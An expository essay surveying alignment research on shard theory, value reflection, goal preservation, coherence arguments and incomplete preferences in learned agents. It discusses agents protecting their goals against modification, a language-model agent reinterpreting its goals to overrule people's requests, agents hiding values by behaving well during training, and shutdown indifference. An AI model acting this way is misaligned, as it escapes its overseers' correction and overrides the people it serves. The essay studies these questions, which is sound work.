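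Turner calls his claim mild because he thinks of a utility function as a tool the agent makes for itself. The shards would reject a function if they could foresee that it would fill the universe with tiny objects that only technically counted as dogs and diamonds. The questioner answered that shards may not be very smart and could choose a bad function by mistake. Competition with other AIs might also push an agent to merge its values before it was ready. Even a function that suited all of the agent's shards might not suit people.

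They also differed about how far the process would go. Turner had noted that the agent wouldn't want to spend much computation on strange situations it didn't expect to meet. The questioner still thought explicit maximization of a single function was the most likely result, since it seemed the best way to guarantee that the shards never clashed again, even in unforeseen situations. It would also make merging with similar agents easier. If Turner is right, coherence will be uneven. An agent that visits the kennel every day has a good reason to fix its rate, but one that goes there once in ten years might never do so.

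### Weighted sums and differing beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what such a compromise must look like under certain conditions. He was thinking of a society and its members. Suppose that each member has a utility function, that society also ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions. For an agent that values dogs and diamonds, this means:

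U = w₁ × (utility from dogs) + w₂ × (utility from diamonds)

If each dog and each diamond counts for 1 unit, the exchange rate r is w₁ / w₂. The theorem shows that some weights exist but doesn't determine their values. It also assumes that the whole society is coherent, so it can't show that an agent's shards will merge. It can only show what form the result would take if they did.

Harsanyi's theorem uses one set of probabilities for everyone. In 2017 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, considered two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. He showed that fixed weights generally don't produce a policy that neither party could improve on without harming the other. Such a policy has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and it must shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicts what the machine observes.

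Suppose two parties have to divide 10 units of some resource tomorrow. The first thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and the second thinks there is a 20% chance. An equal split gives each of them 5. They could agree instead that the first gets everything if it rains and the second gets everything if it stays dry. Each then expects 8, so both prefer the bet. If they start with equal weights and it rains, the weights become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If the same thing happens again, they become 16 to 1. Someone watching the machine might think that rain had changed its goals, although it was only carrying out the original agreement.

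Shards in the same agent might seem to fit Harsanyi's theorem better than Critch's, because they share a world model. In Turner's story, the diamond shard uses the same predictions as the rest of the agent. If the shards have the same beliefs, there are no disagreements to bet on, and fixed weights are enough to combine their values.

But a shared world model may not give the shards shared beliefs. Someone can know that flying is safe and still be too frightened to board a plane. Her fear might reflect a 1% chance of something 100 units bad, or a 0.01% chance of something 10,000 units bad. The expected loss is 1 unit either way, so we can't tell from her refusal whether the fear involves a different belief or a stronger dislike. The difference would matter in a compromise under Critch's rule, because the fear should lose influence after each safe flight if it involves a mistaken belief, but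 keep its weight if it involves only a stronger dislike.

More seriously, both results require each party to have a utility function over every possible outcome. The shard that favours looking at nearby diamonds is active only when some are nearby, and it may not rank other outcomes. Turner himself says shards aren't quite best modelled as rational agents. Before the theorems could apply, the agent would have to extend each shard's preferences to situations where it has never been active. There may be many ways to do that, and choosing one would already settle much of what the agent ends up wanting.

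### When an agent would keep its goals

Once an agent has a consistent set of goals, it may try to keep them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008 with the example of an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to change it so that it enjoys burning them. The change would be a disaster by the agent's present values, since its future self would destroy the books it now wants to protect, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it.

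Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which an agent would change its goals because the change served its existing ones. An agent might drop part of its utility function if storing that part used too many resources. In a conflict, it might gain by adding a real desire for revenge and letting its opponent see it, which would make its threats credible.

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues turned the argument into theorems in 2016. In their model, each action has two components, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function or policy it will have next. They found that the outcome depends on how the agent judges its future. An agent can judge each later step by whatever utility function it will have by then, or judge every step by its present one. If u₁ is its present function and u₂, u₃ and u₄ are the functions it will have later, the two ways of adding up the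 future are:

By its later functions: u₂(step 1) + γ × u₃(step 2) + γ² × u₄(step 3) + …

By its present function: u₁(step 1) + γ × u₁(step 2) + γ² × u₁(step 3) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Their paper calls an agent hedonistic if it uses the first sum. Such an agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the maximum score.

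The second sum is safe only if the agent also predicts how its modified self will behave. Everitt and colleagues call an agent "ignorant" if it assumes that it will keep acting as it does now. Such an agent is indifferent between keeping its goals and changing them, so it may change them for no reason. A "realistic" agent knows that a different version of itself would act differently. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, it never makes a change that is worse by its original utility function.

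For example, suppose that an agent is about to spend three years collecting diamonds, at 10 a year. Before it sets out, it can switch to a function that scores every year at 100 whatever happens, after which it would collect nothing. Ignoring γ, the three agents would compare the options like this:

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 30 | 300 | switches |
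| Ignorant | 30 | 30 | could do either |
| Realistic | 30 | 0 | keeps its goal |

The agent in Turner's story is of the realistic kind by the time it starts to prevent value drift. But the theorem concerns an agent that already has one utility function, and an agent made of shards doesn't have one until after the handshake. Before then, its "present" values depend on where it is. It might lock in a high value for dogs if it gets the chance to rewrite itself at the kennel, or for diamonds if it gets the chance at the jeweller's. Turner recognizes this danger in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which describes a possible "internal coup" in which some shards suddenly cause a change that strengthens them against the rest. An agent could therefore act to preserve its goals at every moment and still end up with goals that depended on when it first learned to edit itself.

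The guarantee for realistic agents also requires perfect planning. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed in 2020 that an agent's performance can get exponentially worse over time if it can modify itself and sometimes makes slightly suboptimal choices. Suppose γ is 0.9 per year and the agent accepts any option that seems at most 1 diamond worse than the best. A loss of 10 diamonds in 22 years counts as only about 1 diamond today, so the agent might accept a modification that leads to that loss. If it couldn't modify itself, it would choose again when the time came and notice that 10 diamonds were at stake, but the modified agent may no longer care. Over 44 years, the same tolerance could allow a loss of about 100 diamonds.

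This is a worst case, and most small mistakes would do less damage. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents with slightly wrong goals, an inaccurate model of the environment, or the wrong γ, and found that the harm didn't grow over time. For the reflection view, the worst case matters most early on, when an agent has just become able to change itself and is still bad at predicting the effects. Saving earlier versions and testing changes on copies would help, but such an agent might also be bad at deciding when to do so.

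### Which values survive reflection

Soares replied to Turner's story in October 2022. He doubted that training would produce much of a diamond value, because an agent that learns to solve hard problems would also pick up goals about understanding the world and using its memory well. Even if the agent did value diamonds, he argued, which values survived reflection would depend heavily on how it resolved its internal conflicts.

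One of his examples is about concern for other people. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some of them could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could resolve it by caring about distant people as much as she cares about those in front of her, or by caring about the people in front of her no more than she cares about distant ones. These two resolutions lead to very different lives.

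The strongest feeling also doesn't always survive reflection. Soares describes someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After reflection, the unease may be what remains. So even if the diamond shard is the strongest influence on an agent during training, we can't conclude that it will shape the agent's final goals.

Turner agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways and that the subject needs much more work, including a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. But he thought there was a straightforward reason to expect the diamond value to survive. If the agent decides mainly on the basis of diamonds and it considers adopting a utility function that would lead to no diamonds, it will predict that outcome and reject the function.

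He also explained the mockery. If a person often enjoys something, that is some evidence that they will endorse it on reflection, but enjoying mockery conflicts directly with kindness and empathy, which are strong in many people and active when they reflect. An agent that values both diamonds and staples faces a conflict only because making each uses materials and energy. It can satisfy both values by specializing, perhaps by making staples from one kind of comet and diamonds from another.

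This is a good answer to the worry that the agent will discard diamonds. It works less well for the bomb example, in which the person keeps her concern for others and has to decide what it covers. Turner's own list of open questions in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* includes a similar case. An agent that values being near diamonds may think of itself as a robot and then learn that it runs on computers spread across a server farm. It would then have to work out what "near" means. The agent can't easily use its old value to rule out a bad answer, because that value was never precise enough to distinguish between answers.

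Turner thinks the agent doesn't need exact definitions, because its diamond shard steers towards typical examples of diamonds. People similarly value friendship without being able to define it. Relying on typical examples should work well for choices between clear diamonds and clear non-diamonds, but the robot's discovery leaves it with no typical example of being near something.

A commenter on Soares's reply suggested that the values most closely tied to the part of an agent that reflects would have a large advantage. Someone who has an urge to eat ice cream whenever she sees it probably doesn't think eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good. When she plans her life, she treats the urge as a fact about herself to work around. An agent might treat most of its shards this way, and its final goals might come almost entirely from one or two values already involved in planning, such as doing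 science or gaining power.

If that is right, a handshake could leave out most of the agent's values. Turner accepts part of this. He says a shard lasts only if it is active during reflection and in a wide range of situations. In his story too, only the shards active at the time take part in the agreement. He expects the diamond shard to meet these conditions because training has used it almost everywhere.

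He also describes something like the commenter's point in people, in the discussion of *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. He worries that people drawn to ambitious moral arguments can suppress parts of themselves that have no sophisticated argument behind them, such as a wish to relax or a special concern for their own mothers. Those values came from experience rather than argument, so he sees no reason why they should need to be justified. But if reflection takes the form of argument, values that are easy to argue for will have an advantage, whether or not they deserve it.

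Another participant treated reflection as one more situation in which training can shape behaviour. Trainers could ask the agent to think about its own values and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. Researchers would still need to find out whether a value learned in mazes is active when the agent thinks about itself, but they could at least investigate this before an agent can rewrite itself. However, an agent that has learned to reach an approved conclusion when asked might reach a different one when it reflects for its own purposes.

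### Language models that reinterpret their goals

Turner wrote about reinforcement learning because he found it easier to think about, although he already thought language models were the more likely route to very capable AI. In 2025, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that an agent built on a language model may change what it pursues by reasoning about its goals in words. It would only need to ask what its goals really meant and act on the answer, without having to understand its weights or strike a bargain among its shards.

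Suppose developers train a model to be helpful and to avoid harm. During a long project, the model gets a request that seems likely to harm the person making it, and tries to work out which aim matters more. It might conclude that being helpful means doing what people ask. Or it might conclude that both aims are really about people's long-term welfare, which could justify overruling many of their requests. If the model has a memory, it can save its conclusion and apply it to later tasks.

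Herd worries that training may reveal little about such conclusions. A model can behave well in millions of short exchanges without having to decide what its goals are as a whole. A more capable agent that works for long periods and remembers what it has concluded would have more opportunities to decide this, and more reason to, since vague or conflicting goals interfere with its work. The agent could see its reinterpretation as a discovery about what it had valued all along.

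This differs from Turner's handshake, where each shard affects the score of the new arrangement, so an arrangement scores lower if a value would lose badly under it. A chain of verbal reasoning could overlook a value entirely because nobody had put it into words. But a conclusion in words doesn't change behaviour by itself. People often decide that they ought to eat less or call their parents more, and then carry on as before. The model's trained habits might likewise override its new interpretation, or lead it to a different one the next time it thinks about the question.

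## The view that learned agents need not become coherent

Arguments that a capable agent will end up with one consistent set of goals usually start from the disadvantages of inconsistency. Critics mostly accept that a capable agent should stop undoing its own work, but they deny that it has to maximize a single utility function to do this. Some also doubt that training or reflection would lead it to maximize one.

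### The money pump

Suppose the woman in the money pump pays 10 cents each time she trades water for milk, milk for juice and juice for water. She starts with a glass of water and $10. After one round she has a glass of water and $9.70, and she is as willing to trade as before. After 33 rounds she has 10 cents left.

Philosophers call her strategy dominated because keeping the water would have been better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. The general argument is that an agent whose preferences break certain rules will follow a dominated strategy if someone offers it the right trades. A very capable agent wouldn't do that, so its preferences must obey the rules.

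The rules are four axioms from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent's choices among gambles fit the maximization of expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy all four:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
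- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same either way.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The woman violates transitivity, but wanting juice in the morning and milk at night doesn't violate any axiom, because the axioms apply to preferences at a single moment.

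The argument also works only if the woman looks ahead to the whole evening, or if something outside her responds to her total loss, such as a training process that penalizes it. If she thinks only about the next swap, every trade gives her what she wants and she has no reason to stop.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that an agent can maximize expected utility without pursuing anything we would call a goal. A utility function may depend on the whole history of events, including the agent's own actions, and then one exists for any behaviour whatsoever:

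U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could score higher. By this function, the woman made the best possible choice in all 99 of her swaps. A robot that only twitches also maximizes expected utility in this sense, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

The theorem doesn't require a utility function that scores only snapshots of the world. Such a function would rule out much more behavior, but it would leave out things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise. So to predict that an agent will gather resources or protect itself, we need the further assumption that it cares about how things turn out. Shah accepted that people might build agents that do, and denied only that we can infer this from an agent's intelligence.

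Katja Grace (2021) argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that agents still face pressure to consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Other defenders of coherence arguments say that developers usually reward agents for results, so an agent that went in circles would get low scores, and training would remove its preference for doing so. That is a good reason to expect agents that care about results, but it depends on how people train them and covers only the kinds of situation that training included.

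One participant imagined a class of teenagers trading pretend shares who don't care about finishing rich but badly want the prices to show their favourite silly numbers. Nobody in this market would take the many easy profits available. Another participant answered that these teenagers would soon run out of pretend money, and that people trading for profit would then set the prices. This answer works because traders who lose money also lose influence. Reinforcement has the role of money inside a learned agent, but a wasteful habit loses very little reinforcement if it is active only in situations that training rarely includes.

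### Options that an agent can't rank

An agent can violate completeness without having circular preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of $10 would make her prefer that pot. But she may still prefer neither after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

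The economist Michael Mandler writes in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (2025) that such gaps can arise when someone regards several conflicting utility functions as reasonable ways to decide. An agent made of shards could easily have gaps for a similar reason. One shard might favour the egg and another the album, with nothing to fix an exchange rate between them.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. Let A be the egg with a $10 note, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The owner prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A. The trader offers her B, and since she doesn't prefer A to B, she may accept. He then offers A-minus for B, and she may accept that too. If she accepts both trades, she ends up with the egg but without the $10.

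The owner's preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, whereas the juice drinker's preferences required every trade. The owner can therefore protect herself by making it a rule never to take an option worse than one she has already declined. Since she has declined A, she refuses A-minus and keeps the album.

Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that she knows which trades are coming, can think ahead, and has transitive preferences. If everything available after the first swap were worse than A, she would foresee this and keep A. So if she swaps, at least one later option is not worse than A. The rule also can't force her to give up a better option for a worse one. If it excludes an option for being worse than A, it also excludes anything worse than that option, because that would be worse than A too.

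Thornley also examined the theorems that writers on AI risk had cited as proof that any agent other than an expected-utility maximizer will follow dominated strategies, and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which describe how a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from someone with inconsistent probabilities, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

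Shah thought this was a strange definition of a coherence theorem, and he offered a small theorem of his own in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*. If an agent has a price for every possible swap and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences aren't circular. But Shah acknowledged that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. He and Thornley turned out to agree on most of the substance.

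Other philosophers are divided. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality, with a money pump for each. His pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so much of his defense depends on cases like the egg and the album. He also assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, and the owner violates this assumption when she refuses A-minus because of an option that is no longer available. Adam Bales concluded in 2023 that the need to avoid exploitation doesn't show that advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximizer. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems to show that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies.

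Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, predicting a learned agent requires knowing whether it will in fact ignore its past choices, and an agent with a memory has an obvious reason to consider them.

### A contract to fill the gaps

A gap in an agent's preferences might leave it worse off on average, even if the gap never causes a certain loss. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with such gaps would therefore gain by filling them, either by committing itself in advance or by modifying itself. Wentworth had earlier argued that a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto, could avoid exploitation without being a utility maximizer as a whole. Nate Soares persuaded him that such a committee would do better with a contract between its members.

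In one example, John and David share a pizza and get several chances to exchange it for one with a randomly chosen topping. Either can veto an exchange. John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3, while David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. They agree that cheese is worst and sausage is best.

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they agree to drop both vetoes. As a pair, they now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

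With some invented frequencies, we can work out what each of them gains:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Average for John | Average for David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Both give way equally often | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| David gives way three times as often | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.4 | 2.0 |

David would refuse the contract in the last row. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by deciding at random, when the two sign, whether each promise will bind. If David's promise binds with probability one third, the expected share of anchovy goes back to 40% and both gain, as in the middle row.

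Wentworth and Lorell claim that something like this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. An agent that kept making such improvements would end up with preferences that fit a utility function. They present this as a sketch and point out its weaknesses. For example, John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they have to agree about which offers are likely.

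### Whether an agent needs the contract

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto, not the gaps. He suggested a different rule called Caprice, named after a similar rule for agents with several sets of probabilities. The agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose freely among the rest. If John and David know that they can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, Caprice forbids keeping the mushroom, because pepperoni is better for both. This gives them the same gain as the contract, without their having to sign it.

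Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose John and David have mushroom, and can get pepperoni only if they first switch to anchovy and are then offered the trade. If the chance of that offer is 60%, switching to anchovy is worth 2.2 to John and 2.4 to David, while keeping the mushroom is worth 2 to John and 1 to David, so Caprice still forbids keeping it. If the chance is 40%, switching is worth 1.8 to John. Caprice then allows them to keep the mushroom, because neither choice is better for both of them.

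Another participant thought that an agent in this position would still be wrong to keep what it has, because the alternative would give it either an improved version of that or something it can't rank against it. Thornley's counterexample is an accountant who turns down a gamble that will probably make her a musician but might leave her an accountant with one more dollar. Her choice doesn't look irrational.

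If Francis and Gustafsson (2025) are right in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, uncertainty does force an agent with gaps in its preferences to rank some gambles. Imagine that a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin lands, the owner has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box gives her the same chances of an egg or an album as the right one, plus a dollar, so Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer it. Their principle doesn't settle the accountant's choice, because she doesn't rank a musician's career at least as high as the one she has.

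By contrast, an agent that can't think ahead may lose a lot because of the gaps in its preferences, but it doesn't know this and so has no motive to fill them. Thornley concludes that Wentworth and Lorell have shown only that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences, which is narrower than what they claimed.

Even the benefit of committing to one option depends on which trades are common. Suppose that in half of cases choosing B would lead to an improved A, and in the other half choosing A would lead to an improved B. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to one option gains nothing. If the first situation arises 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces the chance of a miss to 40%.

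This narrower result may be the one that matters for learned agents. Training acts as the far-sighted designer, since it adjusts the agent according to results the agent didn't foresee, and some situations are always more common in training than others. Thornley accepts that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid.

He also concedes that an agent might not protect the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist a change that would reverse this preference, as the argument for goal preservation implies. But if it has no preference between them, a change that made it always choose x would lead to nothing it now considers worse. Wentworth observed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent was at best indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. So an agent's preferences could become complete even if it gains nothing from the change.

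This matters to Thornley because he hopes to use gaps in an AI's preferences to make it safer. An AI with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would have no reason to give up resources to avoid the early one. He has considered training such an AI to value its current pattern of preferences, including the gaps, but says he wouldn't want to rely on that.

### One quantity or a coalition

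Complete preferences can still include many values, as in Turner's handshake. Turner has called it "anti-natural" for an agent to converge on a single quantity, meaning contrary to how learning forms values. A 2023 forum post, *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?*, raised the same doubt about agents whose every decision serves one fixed utility function. Its author suggested that people, animals and perhaps learned agents in general have values that influence them only in some contexts.

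An agent trained on varied tasks probably starts with several values. To end up pursuing only one, it would later have to give the others zero weight, which is very unlikely if it compromises among them. But people and animals are weak evidence about how an agent would change itself, because none of them could edit their own minds.

Richard Ngo, who proposed value systematization, has since explored the possibility that an agent's goals merge less completely. In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), he treats agents as coalitions whose members keep their own goals and need a fair way to decide together. Maximizing a weighted sum of the members' utilities works poorly if members report their own utilities, because they can gain by exaggerating. For example, suppose one part of a person values a concert at 6 and another values a quiet night in at 5. She should go to the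 concert, but if the second part reports 50, she stays home. That part would gain less from exaggerating if the two parts took turns.

A part of a neural network that bid too strongly, presumably without any intent to deceive, might still win more decisions, be active before more rewards, and so grow stronger. If so, an agent could benefit from a settled procedure for making decisions among its parts, even if they never come to share a goal. Ngo's proposal is at an early stage and doesn't yet predict when a coalition will last and when one member will take over.

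Competition between agents might also remove values that reflection would have kept. Some people expect minds that spend resources on looking after humans to be slowly outcompeted by minds that don't, unless the rest unite to punish the defectors. Others hope that cooperation can be more stable, and point to the complex cell, which benefits from containing mitochondria descended from free-living bacteria. Sceptics reply that mitochondria have very little control over what the cell does, and that people would be horrified to end up in their position.

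This kind of competition favours particular goals more than it favours coherence. A perfectly consistent agent that spends half its resources on gardens would fall behind an equally consistent agent that spends them on growth. A slightly inconsistent agent that spends nearly everything on growth might also overtake the one that spends half on gardens.

### Where consistency pays

Thornley's rules remove more of an agent's freedom than they seem to. After declining the egg and $10, the owner always chooses the album over the egg alone, as if she preferred it. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic complained that Petersen's approach only moves this loss of freedom to the start, when the agent settles on a plan. Thornley agrees that an agent's choices will gradually fill the gaps in its preferences, but says this might take a very long time or never finish, because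 the agent would first have to face a wide enough range of options.

A mathematical result suggests that the critic is right about the situations an agent plans for. Suppose an agent with several utility functions chooses a plan for everything it expects to meet, and can also choose between plans at random. If no other plan is at least as good by all of its functions and better by at least one, then its plan maximizes some weighted sum of them. For example, an agent that expected to visit both the kennel and the jeweller would not plan to make both of the trades that together leave it a dog and two diamonds worse off. In the situations its plan covers, it would act like an agent with complete preferences.

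The gaps in the agent's preferences would still affect what it does. They leave it free to choose among many plans, and so among many sets of weights, and which one it adopts could depend on an accident. The plan also doesn't cover trades the agent never considered, so when one comes up, the agent may still be unable to rank its options.

An agent could try to settle all such cases in advance, but this takes effort. If an agent loses 2 units each time a conflict arises and would use 50 units to resolve it, resolving it is worthwhile only if the agent expects the conflict to arise more than 25 times. Shah similarly allowed in 2018 that a very capable agent might leave a flaw in place because repairing it wasn't worthwhile.

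Rare conflicts may become common if someone profits from them. A trader who noticed the owner's gap between the egg and the album would keep making her new offers. The owner could defend herself by working out exactly what the album is worth to her, but it would be much easier to remember what she had passed up and refuse anything worse. If she forgot each day's trades overnight, this rule would protect her only within a single day. The trader could sell her the album for the egg and $10 one afternoon, then trade the egg back for the album the next morning, leaving her $10 poorer.

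## The view that environment and data determine later values

If the owner of the egg and the album remembered her trades, she would also learn from them. After losing $10 a few times, she might come to distrust strangers who offer trades, or care less about both the egg and the album. Either change would come from her experience rather than from a compromise among her earlier values.

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, thinks the values a mind develops depend much more on the data it learns from than on its architecture (how its parts are arranged and connected). He argued for this in 2023 in his AXRP interview and two essays, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

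Even if an agent's values come entirely from data, they could be hard to change once they have formed, so the data it encounters next won't necessarily matter more than the values it has now. A person's native language, for example, comes from what she heard as a child and usually lasts for life. Pope's evidence supports the claim about architecture much better than the claim about future data, and some of it counts against the latter.

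### What a mind sees when it looks inward

*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* describes every existing learner, human or artificial, as having three levels. The top level determines how learning works, the middle level stores what the learner has learned, and the bottom level applies it to the present situation.

| Level | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Genome | Training code |
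| Middle | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Bottom | Momentary brain activity | Momentary network activity |

People can observe their current desires through introspection, but not how learning formed them. Someone who craves ice cream can notice the craving, and perhaps that it gets stronger in the afternoon. She can't observe the many small changes that eating ice cream made to her brain, or tell from the craving what she would want if she had grown up without it.

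Some theorists concluded, partly by examining their own minds, that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Pope argued that whether training could produce such an agent is a question about the learning process, and that introspection shows only one product of that process. He still thinks introspection provides some evidence. A chatbot's explanation of its own reasoning is often wrong, but the mistakes can help a researcher work out how it reasons.

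Likewise, an agent that reflects on its values and reconciles them has rearranged what it has learned so far, and if it keeps learning, later experience will change that arrangement too. People can do little to alter how their brains learn, but Pope regards reading a book, talking to an expert and running an experiment as ways for them to modify their own minds deliberately.

He also doubts that an agent could settle its values permanently. He used to expect shards to make every trade that would benefit them, and even to insure one another against bad luck. He now thinks this would take far too much computation, because the agent would have to predict which situations it will meet and how often each shard will be active. Even 20 yes-or-no features are enough to describe more than a million different situations. An agent might fix its rate of exchange between dogs and diamonds because it expects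 to visit a kennel every week, and then move to a city without one.

Pope prefers to think of people and AI models as moving from one goal to another as their circumstances change. During an interview, for example, he wanted to explain himself well and not look stupid, and he wasn't choosing each word for its effect on the distant future. On this view, an agent's surroundings affect both which of its existing goals is active now and which goals it learns later.

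### Data, architecture and earlier learning

Engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to process language. They then found that almost the same design could learn to recognize images, process audio and play games. A transformer's abilities therefore depend heavily on its data, and Pope expects the same of its values. He predicts that replacing Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting weights, with a newer one called LION would barely change how nice a language model is. Changing the text the model learned from could affect its niceness much more.

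Lawrence Chan thinks one of shard theory's main claims is a stronger version of this idea, that a large transformer and a large convolutional network (a design long used for images) would acquire broadly similar values if trained on the same data in the same order. He is unsure the claim is true because small networks with different designs can solve the same problem in different ways. In one case, networks learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, by turning the numbers into waves. A small transformer used waves of 3 to 5 frequencies, while a simpler network of similar size used up to 50.

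This result is only indirect evidence about values, because two networks that compute differently could still have the same goals. It shows that networks can perform identically in training and still differ internally, and those differences might matter in unfamiliar situations. Chan expects near-future designs to be mostly new ways of combining large transformers, and these may differ less in their effects than the designs he compared.

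Pope points out that blind and sighted people have much the same moral values despite very different sensory experience. He infers that morality is easy to learn from many kinds of data. That is encouraging for teaching morality to an AI, but it complicates the idea that data determine values, since something must make up for the differences in the data. It could be the reward system that both groups inherit, or their shared culture, because blind and sighted children hear the same stories and get the same praise and blame.

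Another of his examples suggests that earlier learning affects what a network learns from new data. Researchers trained a network to tell whether points on a flat surface lay inside a circle. By the end of training, if they adjusted the network to include one more point just outside the edge, it tended to enlarge the whole circle instead of adding a small bump around that point. A network that had learned a different shape would presumably have changed differently in response to the same point.

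Pope uses the circle example to show that data, more than architecture, determine how a network generalizes. But the data that made the difference were past data, which had already shaped the network's current state. Similarly, two people watching the same football match could learn opposite lessons from a missed foul if one already values fairness and the other values winning.

### When early experience determines the rest

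Chan also attributes to shard theory the claim that an agent's values are highly path dependent, meaning they depend on the order of its training experiences and on chance, as well as on the reward rule. His example is a greedy learner, which always takes the option it currently estimates to be best.

Suppose an agent starts out pessimistic and expects a reward of −5 from each of two paths, but the left path actually gives 1 and the right gives 10. The agent happens to try the left path first, and its estimate for that path moves halfway from −5 to 1, reaching −2. The left path now looks better than the right, so the agent keeps going left as its estimate rises further, and it never tries the right path. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, could sit in a corner forever with its sensors off if it started with a strong enough belief that anything else would be disastrous.

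The greedy learner's values come entirely from its data, but after the first step its own estimates determine which data it gets. The 10 units on the right path are part of its environment but do not affect the learner.

Chan accepts that some path dependence is likely but expects modern training to prevent many extreme cases. Models now learn from huge amounts of text and from examples of human behavior before reinforcement learning begins, and developers can reward curiosity. Training on many different tasks should also remove odd values that lower an agent's reward, unless the agent hides them by behaving well throughout training. He therefore thinks researchers would do better to work on preventing such deception.

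Chan also lists the claim that developers can reliably choose an agent's final values by planning which rewards it receives and when. Turner sketches such a plan in the story about diamonds. Path dependence gives developers some influence, because early lessons last, but it also makes the results harder to predict. If a coin toss decides which path the greedy learner tries first, the same plan can produce two very different agents. Chan agrees that a suitable plan exists in principle but expects it to be hard to find, partly because copies of the small transformer that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with different frequencies.

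Pope seems less committed to path dependence than Chan's list implies. In a note added to the AXRP transcript, he writes that deep learning isn't very delicate or dependent on order, and he cites a study in which image classifiers with different architectures learned to recognize images in much the same order. If values behave like this, developers can expect lessons from small experiments to hold in larger ones. Early accidents would then matter less, and an agent's later values would depend more on the data it continued to receive.

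### Who picks the data

A small invented model shows why it matters who chooses an agent's experience. Suppose a man who values kindness joins a firm that rewards ruthlessness. His kindness starts at a strength of 1, and each step of learning moves it 10% of the way towards whatever his latest experience teaches. The firm teaches a strength of 0. Experience that he picks himself, such as an evening with kind friends, teaches the strength he has now. If v is the present strength of his kindness and s is the share of his experience that he picks, then:

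next v = v × (1 − 0.1 × (1 − s))

| Share of experience he picks | Steps until 90% of his kindness is gone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22 |
| 50% | 45 |
| 90% | about 230 |
| 99% | about 2,300 |
| 100% | never |

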